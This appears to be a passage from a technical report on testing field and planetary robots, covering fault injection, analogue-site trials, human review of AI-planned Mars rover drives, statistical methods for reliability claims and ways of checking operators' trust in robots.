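The agreement score cannot fall below 0. If the operator would refuse slopes above 12 degrees, the rover's software would refuse slopes above 20, and the range considered is 20 degrees, the score is 0.6. Low agreement predicts arguments over who should be driving. But if both put the limit at 20 degrees and the rover starts to fail at 14, their agreement is perfect and both limits reflect too much trust in the rover. The team therefore needs the measured limit as well as the two estimates.

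### Causing faults on purpose

A robot in good condition may pass every test and still fail badly when a part breaks. In fault injection, the team deliberately causes a fault at a time and place where it can rescue the robot. For the rover on the slope, the team might switch off one wheel motor, cover a camera, cut the radio link or feed the software a wrong position.

These tests need a different success criterion, since a rover with a dead motor may be unable to finish the climb. A reasonable requirement is that it detects the fault within ten seconds, stops without sliding more than a metre, and tells the operator what is wrong. The timing of the fault also matters, because the problem that Bu and colleagues found occurred only when their robot lost the signal while moving, and cutting the link while it was parked would not have exposed it.

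ASTM advises testers to use safety ropes (belays) where a robot could be damaged. With a rope, the team could cause faults on a slope that would otherwise be too dangerous, as long as the rope stays slack and doesn't help the rover climb. If the operator doesn't know which runs will contain a fault, the team can use the same test to measure how long the operator takes to notice one.

A team can inject only the faults it thinks of. Logs of past faults, including those from other teams' robots, are a good source of ideas. Combinations are also worth trying, such as a weak battery and a blocked camera.

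### Letting the results choose the next test

A team can plan its tests in advance or use each result to choose the next test. *Inferring Capabilities by Experimentation* (Khadke and Veloso, 2017) describes software that takes the second approach to find out what another robot can do. One robot it tested was a NAO, a small humanoid that kicked a ball.

The software begins with a network of factors that might affect the result, such as the ball's position and the direction of the requested kick, and a range of possible success rates for each situation. Before each experiment, it calculates how much uncertainty would remain after each possible result in every situation it could set up, and chooses the experiment expected to leave the least. In tests with the NAO, this method learned the robot's behaviour faster than picking situations at random.

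A simple calculation shows why such choices help. Suppose the rover has succeeded in 20 out of 20 attempts on packed sand and 1 out of 2 on loose sand. One standard way to estimate a success rate from few trials is to add 1 to the successes and 2 to the attempts, which gives 95% for packed sand and 50% for loose. Another success on packed sand would raise the first estimate by only 0.2 percentage points. Another attempt on loose sand would move the second estimate by 10 points in one direction or the other. (Khadke and Veloso use a more elaborate measure, but the principle is the same.)

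Their software can also detect when its model lacks an important factor. They programmed the NAO to recognise balls of only one size and left ball size out of the software's first model. During its experiments, the software varied extra features such as size at random and checked whether the results depended on them. It correctly identified ball size as the missing factor, added it to the model and began learning again.

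In simulation, the software needed more experiments to find each missing factor when more factors were missing. This was because it could recognise a hidden factor only by seeing different results in the same situation, and it tended to avoid repeating situations. A rover team must also balance testing new conditions, which teaches it most about the factors it already suspects, with repeating runs under apparently identical conditions, which can reveal a factor it has missed. If the rover climbs a slope in the morning but fails on the same slope in the afternoon, something the team did not record has probably changed.

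In a second demonstration, the researchers ran two series of 70 experiments in which a larger robot, a Pepper, picked up 12 types of object. They scored each type separately. When the robot then cleared a table with a person, they used the scores to choose which objects it would pick up, and this improved the pair's performance.

The robots did harmless tasks indoors, and the researchers had programmed the NAO's abilities themselves so they could check the answer. A field team can run far fewer tests, and the most informative one may also be the most likely to wreck the rover. The team can still use the method if it first rules out tests whose worst outcome it can't accept.

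### What each kind of site can miss

The same slope test can give different answers in a simulator, a laboratory, an analogue site and the place of deployment.

| Setting | Main strength | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of combinations, including dangerous ones | Anything absent from the model or wrong in it |
| Laboratory | Exact repetition, which helps to isolate causes | Stones, uneven ground, distance and other everyday untidiness |
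| Analogue site | Natural variety and a whole team at work | Differences from the destination, such as gravity or the presence of GPS |
| Real deployment | The true environment | Ground the team avoids, and results that takeovers hide |

Bu and colleagues give an example of what laboratories miss. They had prepared for many kinds of failure, but in the streets they struggled even to steer a robot in a straight line. They had mounted the drive wheels in the exact centre so that the robot could spin on the spot. Outdoors, small stones lifted the front and back wheels, so the drive wheels lost contact with the ground and the robot got stuck. Moving the wheels would have meant rebuilding much of the robot, so the researchers advise others to take even rough cardboard prototypes outside early.

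Gravity causes a less obvious error in tests of planetary rovers. Engineers often test a lightened rover on Earth so that it weighs as much as the real one will on the Moon. A 73 kg test rover, for example, weighs about as much on Earth as a 440 kg rover would on the Moon. *Using physics-based simulation towards eliminating empiricism in extraterrestrial terramechanics applications* (2024) reports simulations for VIPER, a NASA rover designed to look for lunar ice. In the simulations, such tests made the rover look more capable than it would be on the Moon, because Earth's gravity also presses the sand grains together, which makes the sand stronger and easier to drive on.

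The paper therefore recommends testing the full-weight rover on Earth and using scaling laws to predict how it will move under lower gravity. The operator in our example would have little reason to expect a rover to climb a 15-degree slope on the Moon just because a lightened rover did so on Earth. The scaling-law prediction is still a simulation, though, and the team can check it only when a rover drives on the Moon.

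At an analogue site, a team can test the robot's decisions as well as its driving. *Rover Science Autonomy in Planetary Exploration* (Noe Dobrea, Banks and colleagues, 2025) describes trials of a two-metre rover called Zoë at two sites in Arizona and one in Utah, where the task was to find out how the rocks had formed. In the human-directed trials, scientists who had not seen the site chose each stop and analysed the data before sending the next command. In the rover-directed trials, Zoë identified minerals with its own instruments, updated a map of possible explanations and drove to a nearby place where the explanation was most uncertain.

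At the Utah site, Zoë covered 0.59 km an hour when it chose its own stops, compared with 0.40 km under human direction, and collected more than three times as many readings an hour with its main spectrometer. When the researchers let it search up to 100 metres away for its next stop, instead of 50, it covered 0.87 km an hour, although it also skipped some of the close-up measurements.

The comparison was less controlled than the researchers intended. They planned to keep the number of stops equal, but their hourly rates work out to about 10 stops under human direction and 41 under the rover's. The same scientists also took part in every trial, always starting with the human-directed one. The researchers sensibly locked the rover's starting map before that trial so that the scientists' discoveries could not improve it.

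Speed alone would have been a misleading measure of success. During the first season in Arizona, the rover Zoë's reference table linked kaolinite, a clay mineral, to hot water underground but not to ordinary soil formation, which can also produce it. Zoë repeatedly found kaolinite and wrongly attributed it to hot water, so quick, correct measurements added support to a mistaken explanation. The researchers concluded that another round of review by the scientists would have exposed the error.

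They could also check the answers, because a geologist outside the science team had surveyed each site. A rover team can do the same by having someone measure the slope and soil independently, so the rover's sensors are not the only evidence of the terrain it crossed.

The field tests also had gaps. Zoë used GPS, which Mars does not have, and plants hid some of the soil at the Arizona sites. In a later trial with people playing astronauts, the rover broke down for long periods, and the researchers excluded this downtime from the hours they compared. Excluding it is reasonable for comparing methods of exploration, but an operator estimating what Zoë will achieve in a day needs to include the breakdowns.

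### Checking the AI-planned drives on Mars

Perseverance's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025 show how a team can check a new kind of planning before using it in the real environment. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), generative AI chose the waypoints, a job that human drivers normally do. Anthropic's model Claude analyzed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path.

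Before sending the commands to Perseverance, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. The rover then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers also reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers adjusted the route there.

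The two checks covered different risks. The digital twin could reveal a command that the rover would misinterpret or a predicted position too close to a known hazard. But, like the drivers' repeated simulations, it could not reveal an error in its model of the terrain. The drivers added information that the AI's plan lacked about loose sand, one of the main dangers to a rover.

JPL describes the route as created without input from human planners. That may be true of the first version, but people corrected it before the rover drove it, and the rover also had AutoNav to help it between waypoints. The two drives are good evidence that the whole process can work, but very weak evidence of how often the AI's uncorrected routes would be safe. Anthropic has an interest in presenting the corrections as minor.

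JPL could test the planner separately without risking the rover. It could give drivers an unlabeled mix of AI-planned and human-planned routes and count how many they would reject or change. Any waypoint a driver moved would count as help. A route that drivers changed might still have been safe, so the team could also simulate the original versions, preferably on terrain the rover has already crossed and measured.

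### When a team prepares for the course

Teams can practise standard courses, which is a well-known drawback. NIST intends this, saying that the tests are "not intended to surprise anybody" and that people should practise them to improve their designs and techniques. Someone who practises on sand may well get better at driving on sand in general, but may instead learn only the positions of four cones.

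ASTM's scoring rules can increase the effect. The 2017 edition allows several trials of the same robot and counts the latest 30 consecutive repetitions. Suppose a robot fails 8 of its first 20 repetitions and 3 of the next 30. Its official record is 27 successes in 30, or 90%, but its full record is 39 in 50, or 78%. If the improvement came from the operator's practice on that bed, the first 20 repetitions may better predict how the robot will perform on a slope that nobody has driven before.

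Testing should keep the standard course and add tests that a team can't rehearse. The fixed course is needed to compare robots tested in different places and years. ASTM's 2024 edition already suggests running the sand test first in controlled conditions and then during training exercises, to measure how much performance drops when the light, weather or radio signal changes.

For the rover, the testers could announce the range of slopes, grain sizes and faults in advance, but draw the combination at random on the day. The hidden versions must stay within the range of the claim, because a failure on a 30-degree slope is not evidence against a claim about 5 to 20 degrees. The testers should also report scores for the practised and hidden courses separately. If the rover succeeds in 28 of 30 attempts on the practised course but only 18 of 30 on the hidden ones, the gap suggests that the practised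 score will not carry over to new ground.

People who did not build the robot and will not profit from its success should choose the hidden versions, decide what counts as a failure and hold the stop button. Developers still need to be present because they know how to run the robot safely and can explain an odd result, but they shouldn't be able to discard an attempt after seeing how it ended.

The last trial should take place on ground that neither the developers nor the operators have seen. The testers survey it first. The operators receive only the maps and pictures they would have on a real mission, and before the rover moves, they write down their estimate of its chance of success on each slope. Nobody changes the software during the trial. If the team uses the results to improve the rover, the next version needs a new site, because the old one is no longer unfamiliar.

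## How many trials does a claim about reliability need?

Ten successes in ten trials support only the claim that a robot succeeds at least 74% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence. A claim of 95% reliability needs 59 trials without a failure, and a claim of 99% needs 299. Few field teams can run that many trials, so most need other evidence as well.

The 74% comes from asking how unreliable a rover could plausibly be and still succeed in all ten trials. A rover that succeeds 80% of the time has an 11% chance of doing so (0.8¹⁰), which is too high to dismiss. At a success rate of 74%, the chance falls to 5%, and for any less reliable rover it is lower still. Statisticians therefore call 74% the lower 95% confidence bound. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rover's success rate is above 74%, because to state that probability the team would also have to say what it believed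 about the rover before the trials.

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot control software automatically, gives ranges with an upper end as well as a lower one, using an approximate formula called the Wilson interval. After ten trials, the range is 72% to 100% for ten successes, 60% to 98% for nine and 49% to 94% for eight. A robot with ten successes may therefore be no better than one with eight. According to *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), papers commonly report a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether "100%" means 10 out of 10 or 300 out of 300.

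### Testing without a failure

If a robot's success rate is R and the trials are independent, its chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of R with confidence C, the team needs enough successes to make this chance no more than 1 − C. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives the number of trials:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95% reliability at 95% confidence, the formula gives ln(0.05) / ln(0.95), or 58.4, which the team rounds up to 59 trials. Jose (2023) calls the formula the success run theorem and gives a less demanding example, in which 22 successes support 90% reliability at 90% confidence.

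At 95% confidence, the number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the claimed failure rate, so a failure rate ten times lower needs ten times as many trials. A claim of 99.9% reliability needs 2,995 trials. Field teams often need high reliability because a mission consists of many drives. A rover that succeeds on 95% of drives has a 36% chance of completing 20 in a row, compared with 82% for one that succeeds on 99%.

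### What one failure costs

After a failure, the team needs the exact binomial bound, which counts every result at least as good as the one it observed. For nine successes in ten, the bound is the value of R that solves this equation:

10R⁹(1 − R) + R¹⁰ = 0.05

The first term is the chance of exactly nine successes, and the second is the chance of ten. The solution is 61%, so one failure lowers the bound by 13 points. The same calculation shows how many trials a team needs if it allows for failures from the start:

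| Reliability claimed, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

By this method, the threshold of 27 successes in 30 that ASTM suggests for response robots supports a claim of 76%, not 90%.

A test that allows no failures can also reject a reliable robot. A rover that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. If the team plans 93 trials and allows one failure, the same rover has a 76% chance of passing. The team has to choose the plan before testing starts. Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, warns against lowering the confidence level to save a claim after a failure.

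### Adding what the operator already believes

Bayes' rule lets a team combine trial results with an earlier belief, called a prior. For a success rate, the usual prior is a beta distribution, as in Guo and Yang's model of trust, but here each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β:

expected success rate = (α + successes) / (α + β + trials)

The sum α + β works like a number of imaginary trials. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) call it a "pseudo-count" in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*. Suppose a sceptical operator starts with α = 5 and β = 5, a confident one with α = 38 and β = 2, and both then watch the same ten trials.

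| Result | Sceptical operator's estimate | Confident operator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trials | 50% | 95% |
| 10 successes | 75% | 96% |
| 9 successes | 70% | 94% |
| 5 successes | 50% | 86% |

After ten successes, the sceptic gives a 4% chance that the rover's true success rate is above 90%, while the confident operator gives 96%. They saw the same trials, so the difference comes from their priors. In the last row, the rover has failed half the time, but the confident operator still expects it to succeed 86% of the time because the operator's prior carries the weight of 40 imaginary trials and there were only 10 real ones.

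The 86% estimate is reasonable if the operator has watched this rover succeed 38 times and fail twice on similar ground, because it then rests on 50 real trials. If the operator has only a general feeling that the rover is good, the prior counts 40 trials that nobody ran. The team should therefore ask which past runs the prior represents. A flat prior, with α and β both equal to 1, adds very little, reducing the number of successes needed to claim 95% reliability from 59 to 58.

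Zhao, Robu and colleagues use a range of priors instead of one exact prior. In our example, the team might put the rover's success rate at 80% to 95% and give that belief the weight of 10 to 40 trials. After nine successes in ten, the range narrows to 82% to 94%. After five successes in ten, it widens to 65% to 86%, a sign that the test results conflict with the operators' experience. They tried the method on a simulated underwater robot that turns valves, and proposed using this widening to detect unexpected conditions during a mission.

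### What breaks the formulas

All these calculations assume that, for a given success rate, the outcome of one trial does not change the chance of success in the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why failures cluster. A system may stay for a while in conditions that make it fail, a first failure may corrupt its software, or its surroundings may become steadily more difficult.

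Successes can cluster too. Suppose a rover completes 60 drives, ten on each of six patches of sand. These support a claim of 95% reliability if the drives are independent, but only 61% if the result depends entirely on the patch, because the team then has just six independent results. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao consider independence reasonable when the software and its surroundings effectively reset between uses. A rover team can get closer to this by restarting the software and spreading the trials over different days and patches.

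The trials also have to match the mission. Suppose a rover succeeds on 99% of drives on firm ground and 40% of drives on sand. If 90% of the test drives are on firm ground, the measured success rate will be about 93%, but on a mission with half its drives on sand, the rate will be about 70%. More trials with the same mix would make the team more confident in the 93% figure without correcting it, so the team should estimate the success rate on each kind of ground separately and weight those rates by the mission's proportions.

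Software changes cause a similar problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts tests as evidence for a reliability claim only if the team ran them on the same version of the software. Suppose a rover fails on trials 12, 25 and 41 out of 60, and engineers change its software after each failure. If the team treats the three failures as fixed and counts the other 57 trials, it can claim 95% reliability. But only the last 19 trials tested the current version, and they support a claim of 85%. The earlier trials may still be good evidence about parts that the changes could not affect, such as the wheels.

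A team can also mislead itself by deciding when to stop as the results come in. Suppose it plans to require 59 trials without a failure, but after one failure it extends the test to 93. A rover with a true success rate of 95% then has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it has two ways to pass. Starting again after each failure is much worse. A rover that succeeds 80% of the time has only a 4% chance of 14 successes in a row on the first attempt, but if the team keeps restarting the count, the rover has about a 60% chance of getting such a run within 100 trials.

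### Tests that allow early stopping

A sequential test lets the team check the results after every trial without raising the chance of a false claim. Abraham Wald developed an early version in the 1940s. To test whether a rover succeeds more than 80% of the time, the team first guesses how well it really performs, say 95%, and then keeps a score:

1. The score starts at 1.
2. Each success multiplies it by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19.
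3. Each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25.
4. If the score reaches 20, the team stops and makes the claim.

If the rover's true success rate is exactly 80%, the average multiplier is 1 (0.8 × 1.1875 + 0.2 × 0.25), and if the rate is lower, it is below 1. In either case the score does not tend to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the team continues. If the guess of 95% is wrong, the test may take longer, but the limit on false claims still holds.

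The rover needs 18 successes in a row to reach 20, compared with 14 in a test of fixed length. In return, a failure doesn't end the test. The rover can still pass with 26 successes and one failure, or with 34 successes and two failures.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to comparing two control policies, the programs that choose a robot's actions. A field team faces the question of which policy is better whenever it updates its software. The team sets a maximum number of trials in advance, and the paper's test, called STEP, spreads the permitted 5% chance of a false claim over those trials, so that each early check of the results uses only a little of it.

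The researchers tried STEP and two older sequential tests on real robot arms. In a towel-folding task, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the other in 92%, and the tests could have stopped after 17 to 23 trials of each. In a spill-cleaning task, a single policy succeeded 80% of the time with familiar objects and 28% with unfamiliar ones, and the tests needed only 7 to 14 trials of each. But when two policies put a carrot on a plate 68% and 76% of the time, none of the tests could decide between them after 100 trials of each. A team can therefore quickly detect an update that makes a robot much less reliable, but it will probably miss an 8-point drop in success rate if it runs only a few dozen trials.

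Partial credit can shorten a test. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, point out that a robot that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero. Their test, N-SCORE, compares two robots. It marks each trial from 0 to 1 and multiplies a running score by 1 plus a fraction of the difference between the robots' marks. With a fraction of a half and marks of 0.9 and 0.4, the score rises by 25%. On existing robot data, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-length tests, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that counted only success and failure. However, partial credit measures average progress, so a rover that always gets 90% of the way up a slope may score well without ever reaching the top.

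A team that compares many versions also has more chances to be wrong, since ten versions make 45 pairs. *AnyRank* (2026) describes a sequential method for ranking several policies that limits false claims across all the pairs. It also warns that robot tests are often too small for statistical methods that work only with large samples.

### Assuming the least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is for teams that can defend part of a prior but not the whole distribution. For example, a team might argue from design checks and similar robots that it is 80% confident the rover fails on no more than 1% of drives. Many priors fit that statement, and CBI uses the one that gives the least support to the team's reliability claim.

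Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove what this curve looks like. After n trials without a failure, the worst case is that a rover that meets the goal only just meets it, and one that doesn't is only slightly worse than the claim allows. Such a rover is the hardest kind of bad rover to catch. The confidence the team can defend is:

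confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here θ is the team's prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the goal ε, and p is the highest failure rate the claim allows. If the goal is 1% and the team wants to claim 95% reliability with 95% confidence, it needs these numbers of trials without a failure:

| Prior confidence that the rover meets the 1% goal | Trials needed |
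|---|---|
| 90% | 19 |
| 80% | 38 |
| 50% | 72 |
| 10% | 125 |

Without any prior, the team needed 59 trials. CBI can therefore require fewer trials or more, depending on the prior the team can justify before testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues found the same with self-driving cars. To support a claim that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the standard method requires 275 million miles without a death. CBI requires 69 million if the company was already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if it was only 10% confident.

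One failure greatly increases the number of trials that CBI requires. Suppose the team is 80% confident that the rover meets the 1% goal and is also sure that the failure rate isn't below 0.1%. One failure then raises the number of trials from 38 to 110. After a failure, the least favourable curve is one in which a rover that meets the goal almost never fails, so the failure suggests that this rover doesn't meet it. The team also can't use CBI to claim anything better than its goal. Even 10,000 successes would not support a claim of 99.5% reliability if the team's only prior argument was for 99%.

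Reusing results from different conditions requires a further assumption. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the habit of either counting all the old evidence or discarding it all. In its example, if an assessor is 90% confident that a self-driving car is at least as safe in summer as in winter, a thousand winter scenarios without a failure are worth about 120 summer ones. This is little help to a rover team that tests on easy ground before a harder mission, because the team can't argue that the mission is at least as safe as the test.

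The 2020 study applied a similar method to software updates as well as new cities. If a car had driven 69 million miles without a death and the company was 99% confident that the new version was no worse, the new version needed about 19 million more miles. At 80% confidence, it needed about 170 million, more than the old version had needed. The company had strong arguments for the old version's safety but was relying only on its belief that the update had done no harm.

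Using CBI to study correlated tests, Salako and Zhao found that a record without failures sometimes gives less confidence than one with a few, if the assessor doubts that the trials are independent. A robot might alternate between long good spells and long bad ones, and a perfect record could mean only that a bad spell hasn't started yet. An isolated failure followed by more successes is evidence against such long bad spells.

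A reliability claim also depends on how much detail the log records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studied software that decides whether a car should brake. This software can fail by stopping the car needlessly or by missing a real danger. If the log records only that a failure occurred, not which kind, even a cautious analysis may be dangerously optimistic. A rover team should likewise record needless stops separately from missed hazards.

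For a robot with few missions, CBI mostly shows how much of a claim depends on the prior. In the rover example, ten successful trials raise the team's defensible confidence in 95% reliability from 80% to only 86%. The estimated chance of a catastrophe depends even more on the prior. Suppose a team has completed ten missions without losing its robot. With Zhao, Robu and colleagues' method, it can defend an expected chance of catastrophe on the next mission of about 0.4% if it was 90% sure beforehand that the robot could never fail catastrophically, but 2.6% if it was 50% sure. In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) therefore recommend giving a range for the rate of events that nobody has yet observed.

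### When repetition is not enough

Many field teams can't show high reliability by repeating the whole mission, but they can often test parts of the robot hundreds of times on a bench. Suppose a drive depends on five parts, and each one completes 459 tests without a failure. The team can then claim 99% reliability for each part with 99% confidence. Adding up the five 1% failure rates, and the five 1% chances that a claim is wrong, gives 95% confidence that faults in these parts will spoil no more than 5% of drives. But bench tests may miss failures that parts cause in one another. Curiosity's single-wheel test, for example, left out the force from the other five wheels.

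A team can learn more from each trial by measuring the safety margin, or how close the robot comes to failing. Suppose a team tilts a bed of sand until the rover slips, repeats this ten times, and finds an average limit of 22 degrees with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. If the limits follow a bell curve, the team can use a standard table for ten measurements, which sets the lower bound 3.98 standard deviations below the average, at about 14 degrees. It can then claim with 95% confidence that the rover has at least a 99% chance of holding on a 14-degree slope. If the team recorded only whether the rover slipped at 14 degrees, it would need 299 trials without a slip to make the same claim. Using so few trials depends on the bell curve, though, and ten measurements can't show whether the curve is right about rare failures. For example, loose stones might make the rover slip at 10 degrees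 once in 50 attempts.

A team can also make a narrower claim. A claim limited to packed sand, slopes of up to 10 degrees and daylight still needs 59 successes for 95% reliability, but the rover is more likely to achieve them than if the claim covered all sand in any light. The operators then have to keep the rover within those conditions.

Different kinds of failure may also need different standards. *Bayesian zero-failure reliability demonstration*, a thesis from Durham University, examines how many tests minimise the combined cost of testing and later failures. If a failed drive wastes an hour, ten successes and a claim of 74% reliability may be enough. If the rover might roll over and be lost, the team needs a much stronger claim about rollovers, which it can support with bench tests and measured margins.

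## How can a team check its trust before committing the robot?

A team can check its trust by having operators estimate in writing, before the trials, the robot's chance of success under each condition, and comparing those estimates with the results. Field teams have used most of these steps separately, but none of the teams described so far used them all together. The best-known schemes for managing trust in military and space robots mostly record whether people accept the robot, without checking whether their expectations of it are accurate.

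### Forecast, test, score, change

The procedure has five steps:

1. The team writes a testable claim for each condition the mission may involve, such as driving 20 metres up a 15-degree slope of loose sand without help.
2. Each operator privately writes down a probability of success for each condition, the reason for it, and the past runs it is based on.
3. Staff who neither built the robot nor operate it run the trials in random order and decide which attempts failed. They don't see the forecasts until the trials are over.
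4. The team works out each operator's Brier score for each condition.
5. Where a forecast was badly wrong, the team changes the operating envelope, the training or the robot. The operators then make new forecasts for ground they have not seen.

Each part has precedents. The experts on Autosub3 and Nereid-UI wrote down probabilities of loss, and the Arctic workshops revisited their estimates after the campaign. Independent testing is standard in defence. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is mainly for government test teams that are independent of the developer. It recommends continuous testing and certifying a system task by task, but acknowledges that measures for teams of people and autonomous machines "are not yet comprehensive or mature". After Curiosity's wheels were damaged, its team changed the rover's routes and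 software.

A team could check its trust by having the robot's own operators forecast how it will perform in each condition, then scoring those forecasts against trials that other people run. This method is this report's own synthesis, and nobody has shown that teams that use it lose fewer robots.

Suppose two operators forecast four conditions, and the testers run ten trials of each.

| Condition | Operator A | Operator B | Successes in 10 | Response |
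|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed sand | 90% | 90% | 9 | None |
| Loose sand | 90% | 40% | 4 | Keep the robot off it, and have B explain the signs of trouble to A |
| Packed sand, radio link lost | 90% | 90% | 5 | Find and fix the fault, then test again |
| Scattered rocks | 50% | 50% | 9 | Run more trials, and consider allowing it |

Operator A's Brier score is 0.31 and B's is 0.25, but the separate rows are more useful than either overall score because they show what to change. One operator already knew about the problem on loose sand, so the team can pass that knowledge on. Neither expected trouble when the radio link failed, so more training from the same people would not have helped.

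The team should decide beforehand how large a gap it will act on. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time would manage five or fewer successes in only about one in 600 series of ten trials. It would manage seven or fewer in about one in 14, so seven successes would be a reason for more trials rather than a redesign. Nine successes on rocks show that both operators were probably too pessimistic, but they support a claim of only 61% reliability.

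### Readiness levels for space robots

NASA has long rated how mature a technology is on a scale from 1 to 9, called technology readiness levels. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) proposes two such scales for autonomous spacecraft and rovers, one for capability and one for trust. The scales came from a working group of the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites.

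The levels of the trust scale differ in who must find the system's performance acceptable and understandable, and under what conditions. At levels 1 and 2, that person is the designer. At levels 3 and 4, it is a tester, and by level 4 the test covers several conditions, including some likely to cause errors. An operator must be satisfied in simulation at level 5, in a relevant environment at level 6 and in the real environment at level 7. Level 8 adds a range of conditions, including some known to cause errors. At level 9, the whole community of operators accepts and understands the system.

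Hobbs and colleagues plot the trust scale against the maturity scale. They count high trust in an immature system as overconfidence, and low trust in a mature one as underconfidence. The plot is a useful warning for a programme manager, because it shows at a glance when operators have accepted a system nobody has tested in space. The requirement that operators see the system in conditions where it makes errors is also useful, because a demonstration of successes alone teaches them little about its limits.

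But the levels can't show whether trust is calibrated. "Acceptable" could mean a 70% chance of success to one operator and 99% to another, and neither has to write down a number. The top level also depends on agreement among operators. If one operator rejects a docking system because she has noticed a real fault, the system stays below level 9, but it could reach level 9 if she were persuaded to drop her objection.

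The scales have not been validated either. Their only worked example is a hypothetical satellite that learns to dock, and the paper calls the definitions a starting point and asks readers to report how they work in practice. The definitions also need editing, because level 6 on the capability scale requires code that meets all flight standards, while level 7 repeats the wording of level 3 and requires only "early prototypes".

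### Managing trust during a mission

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes measuring trust throughout a mission and acting when it falls too low. The proposal is meant for search-and-rescue teams, including teams that form in an emergency and have never used the robot.

Before the mission, team members answer a short trust questionnaire and learn how the robot makes decisions. They also agree on a concept of operations, a document that assigns responsibilities and states when the robot must hand back control. During the mission, software estimates trust from signs such as how often people intervene, how quickly they respond, where they look and how closely they move in step with the robot. Each robot keeps two models, one of how far it can rely on its teammates and one of how far they trust it. Afterwards, the team compares the estimates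 with what people did and simulates what would have happened if it had acted differently.

The aim is trust that is "good enough" for the task. If trust is too low, the robot can explain itself or apologise, or a person can take more control so the task needs less trust. If trust is too high, the robot can warn people about its limits, which Webb and Hunt call trust dampening.

People may trust a robot enough to cooperate with it and still trust it more than its performance justifies. In the researchers' experiment, 22 people searched a room with two robots while the experimenters deliberately interrupted communications. One participant complained that in a real gas leak, "I'd be dead". It was reasonable to lose trust in a robot that hadn't come when called. Winning that trust back without fixing the radio would, like an apology, raise trust without making the robot more reliable.

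In the experiment, changes in trust, measured by questionnaire, correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. This is early evidence that movement might indicate trust, but it comes from one small study that didn't relate either measure to the robot's success rate. The overall proposal is an outline, and Webb and Hunt say its measures need more research.

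A field team could adopt some of it now. The team would use the concept of operations to settle, before the mission, when an operator may take over. The debriefing afterwards is a natural time to score forecasts. The questionnaire could include a probability of success for each task, with almost no extra effort.

### Army trials that recorded trust and performance

*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or artificial intelligence studied trust directly, and that most tried to build more trustworthy machines instead. The Army's trials are an exception. They had soldiers work with real robots and recorded how well the teams did, so they come closer to the forecast-and-score procedure than the two schemes above do.

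In October 2018, a crew of soldiers and a crew of marines operated an armed robotic vehicle at Fort Benning in Georgia. They were the first military crews to use it. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) reports the crews' scores from runs with no ammunition, with blanks and with live rounds, and their comments on training, displays and trust.

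A larger trial followed at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) gives results for four crews. Each crew attempted seven firing exercises, scored out of 100, and needed 70 points to qualify in each. Three crews scored at least 600 out of 700. The fourth, the least experienced, scored 299 because it was slow to find and engage targets. Together, the crews qualified in 23 of the 28 exercises.

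Even so, their trust in the vehicles was low. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, the operators who drove the vehicles gave them an average trustworthiness rating of 1.6, and the gunners gave them an average of 3.5. Every average rating of the vehicles was below neutral.

The high scores and low ratings don't show that the crews undertrusted the robots, because they measure different things. Soldiers did many of the tasks by hand, so the scores largely reflect their own skill at finding and hitting targets. The ratings concern the vehicle's intelligence, safety and ability to act by itself. They may have been accurate, since the vehicle could move only slowly in autonomous mode and technical problems were common. To find out, the Army would have had to ask the soldiers how well they expected the vehicle to drive itself, then measure how well it did.

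The gunners also rated the vehicle's self-driving poorly, although they had not used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them, so the gunners' ratings may not be independent evidence.

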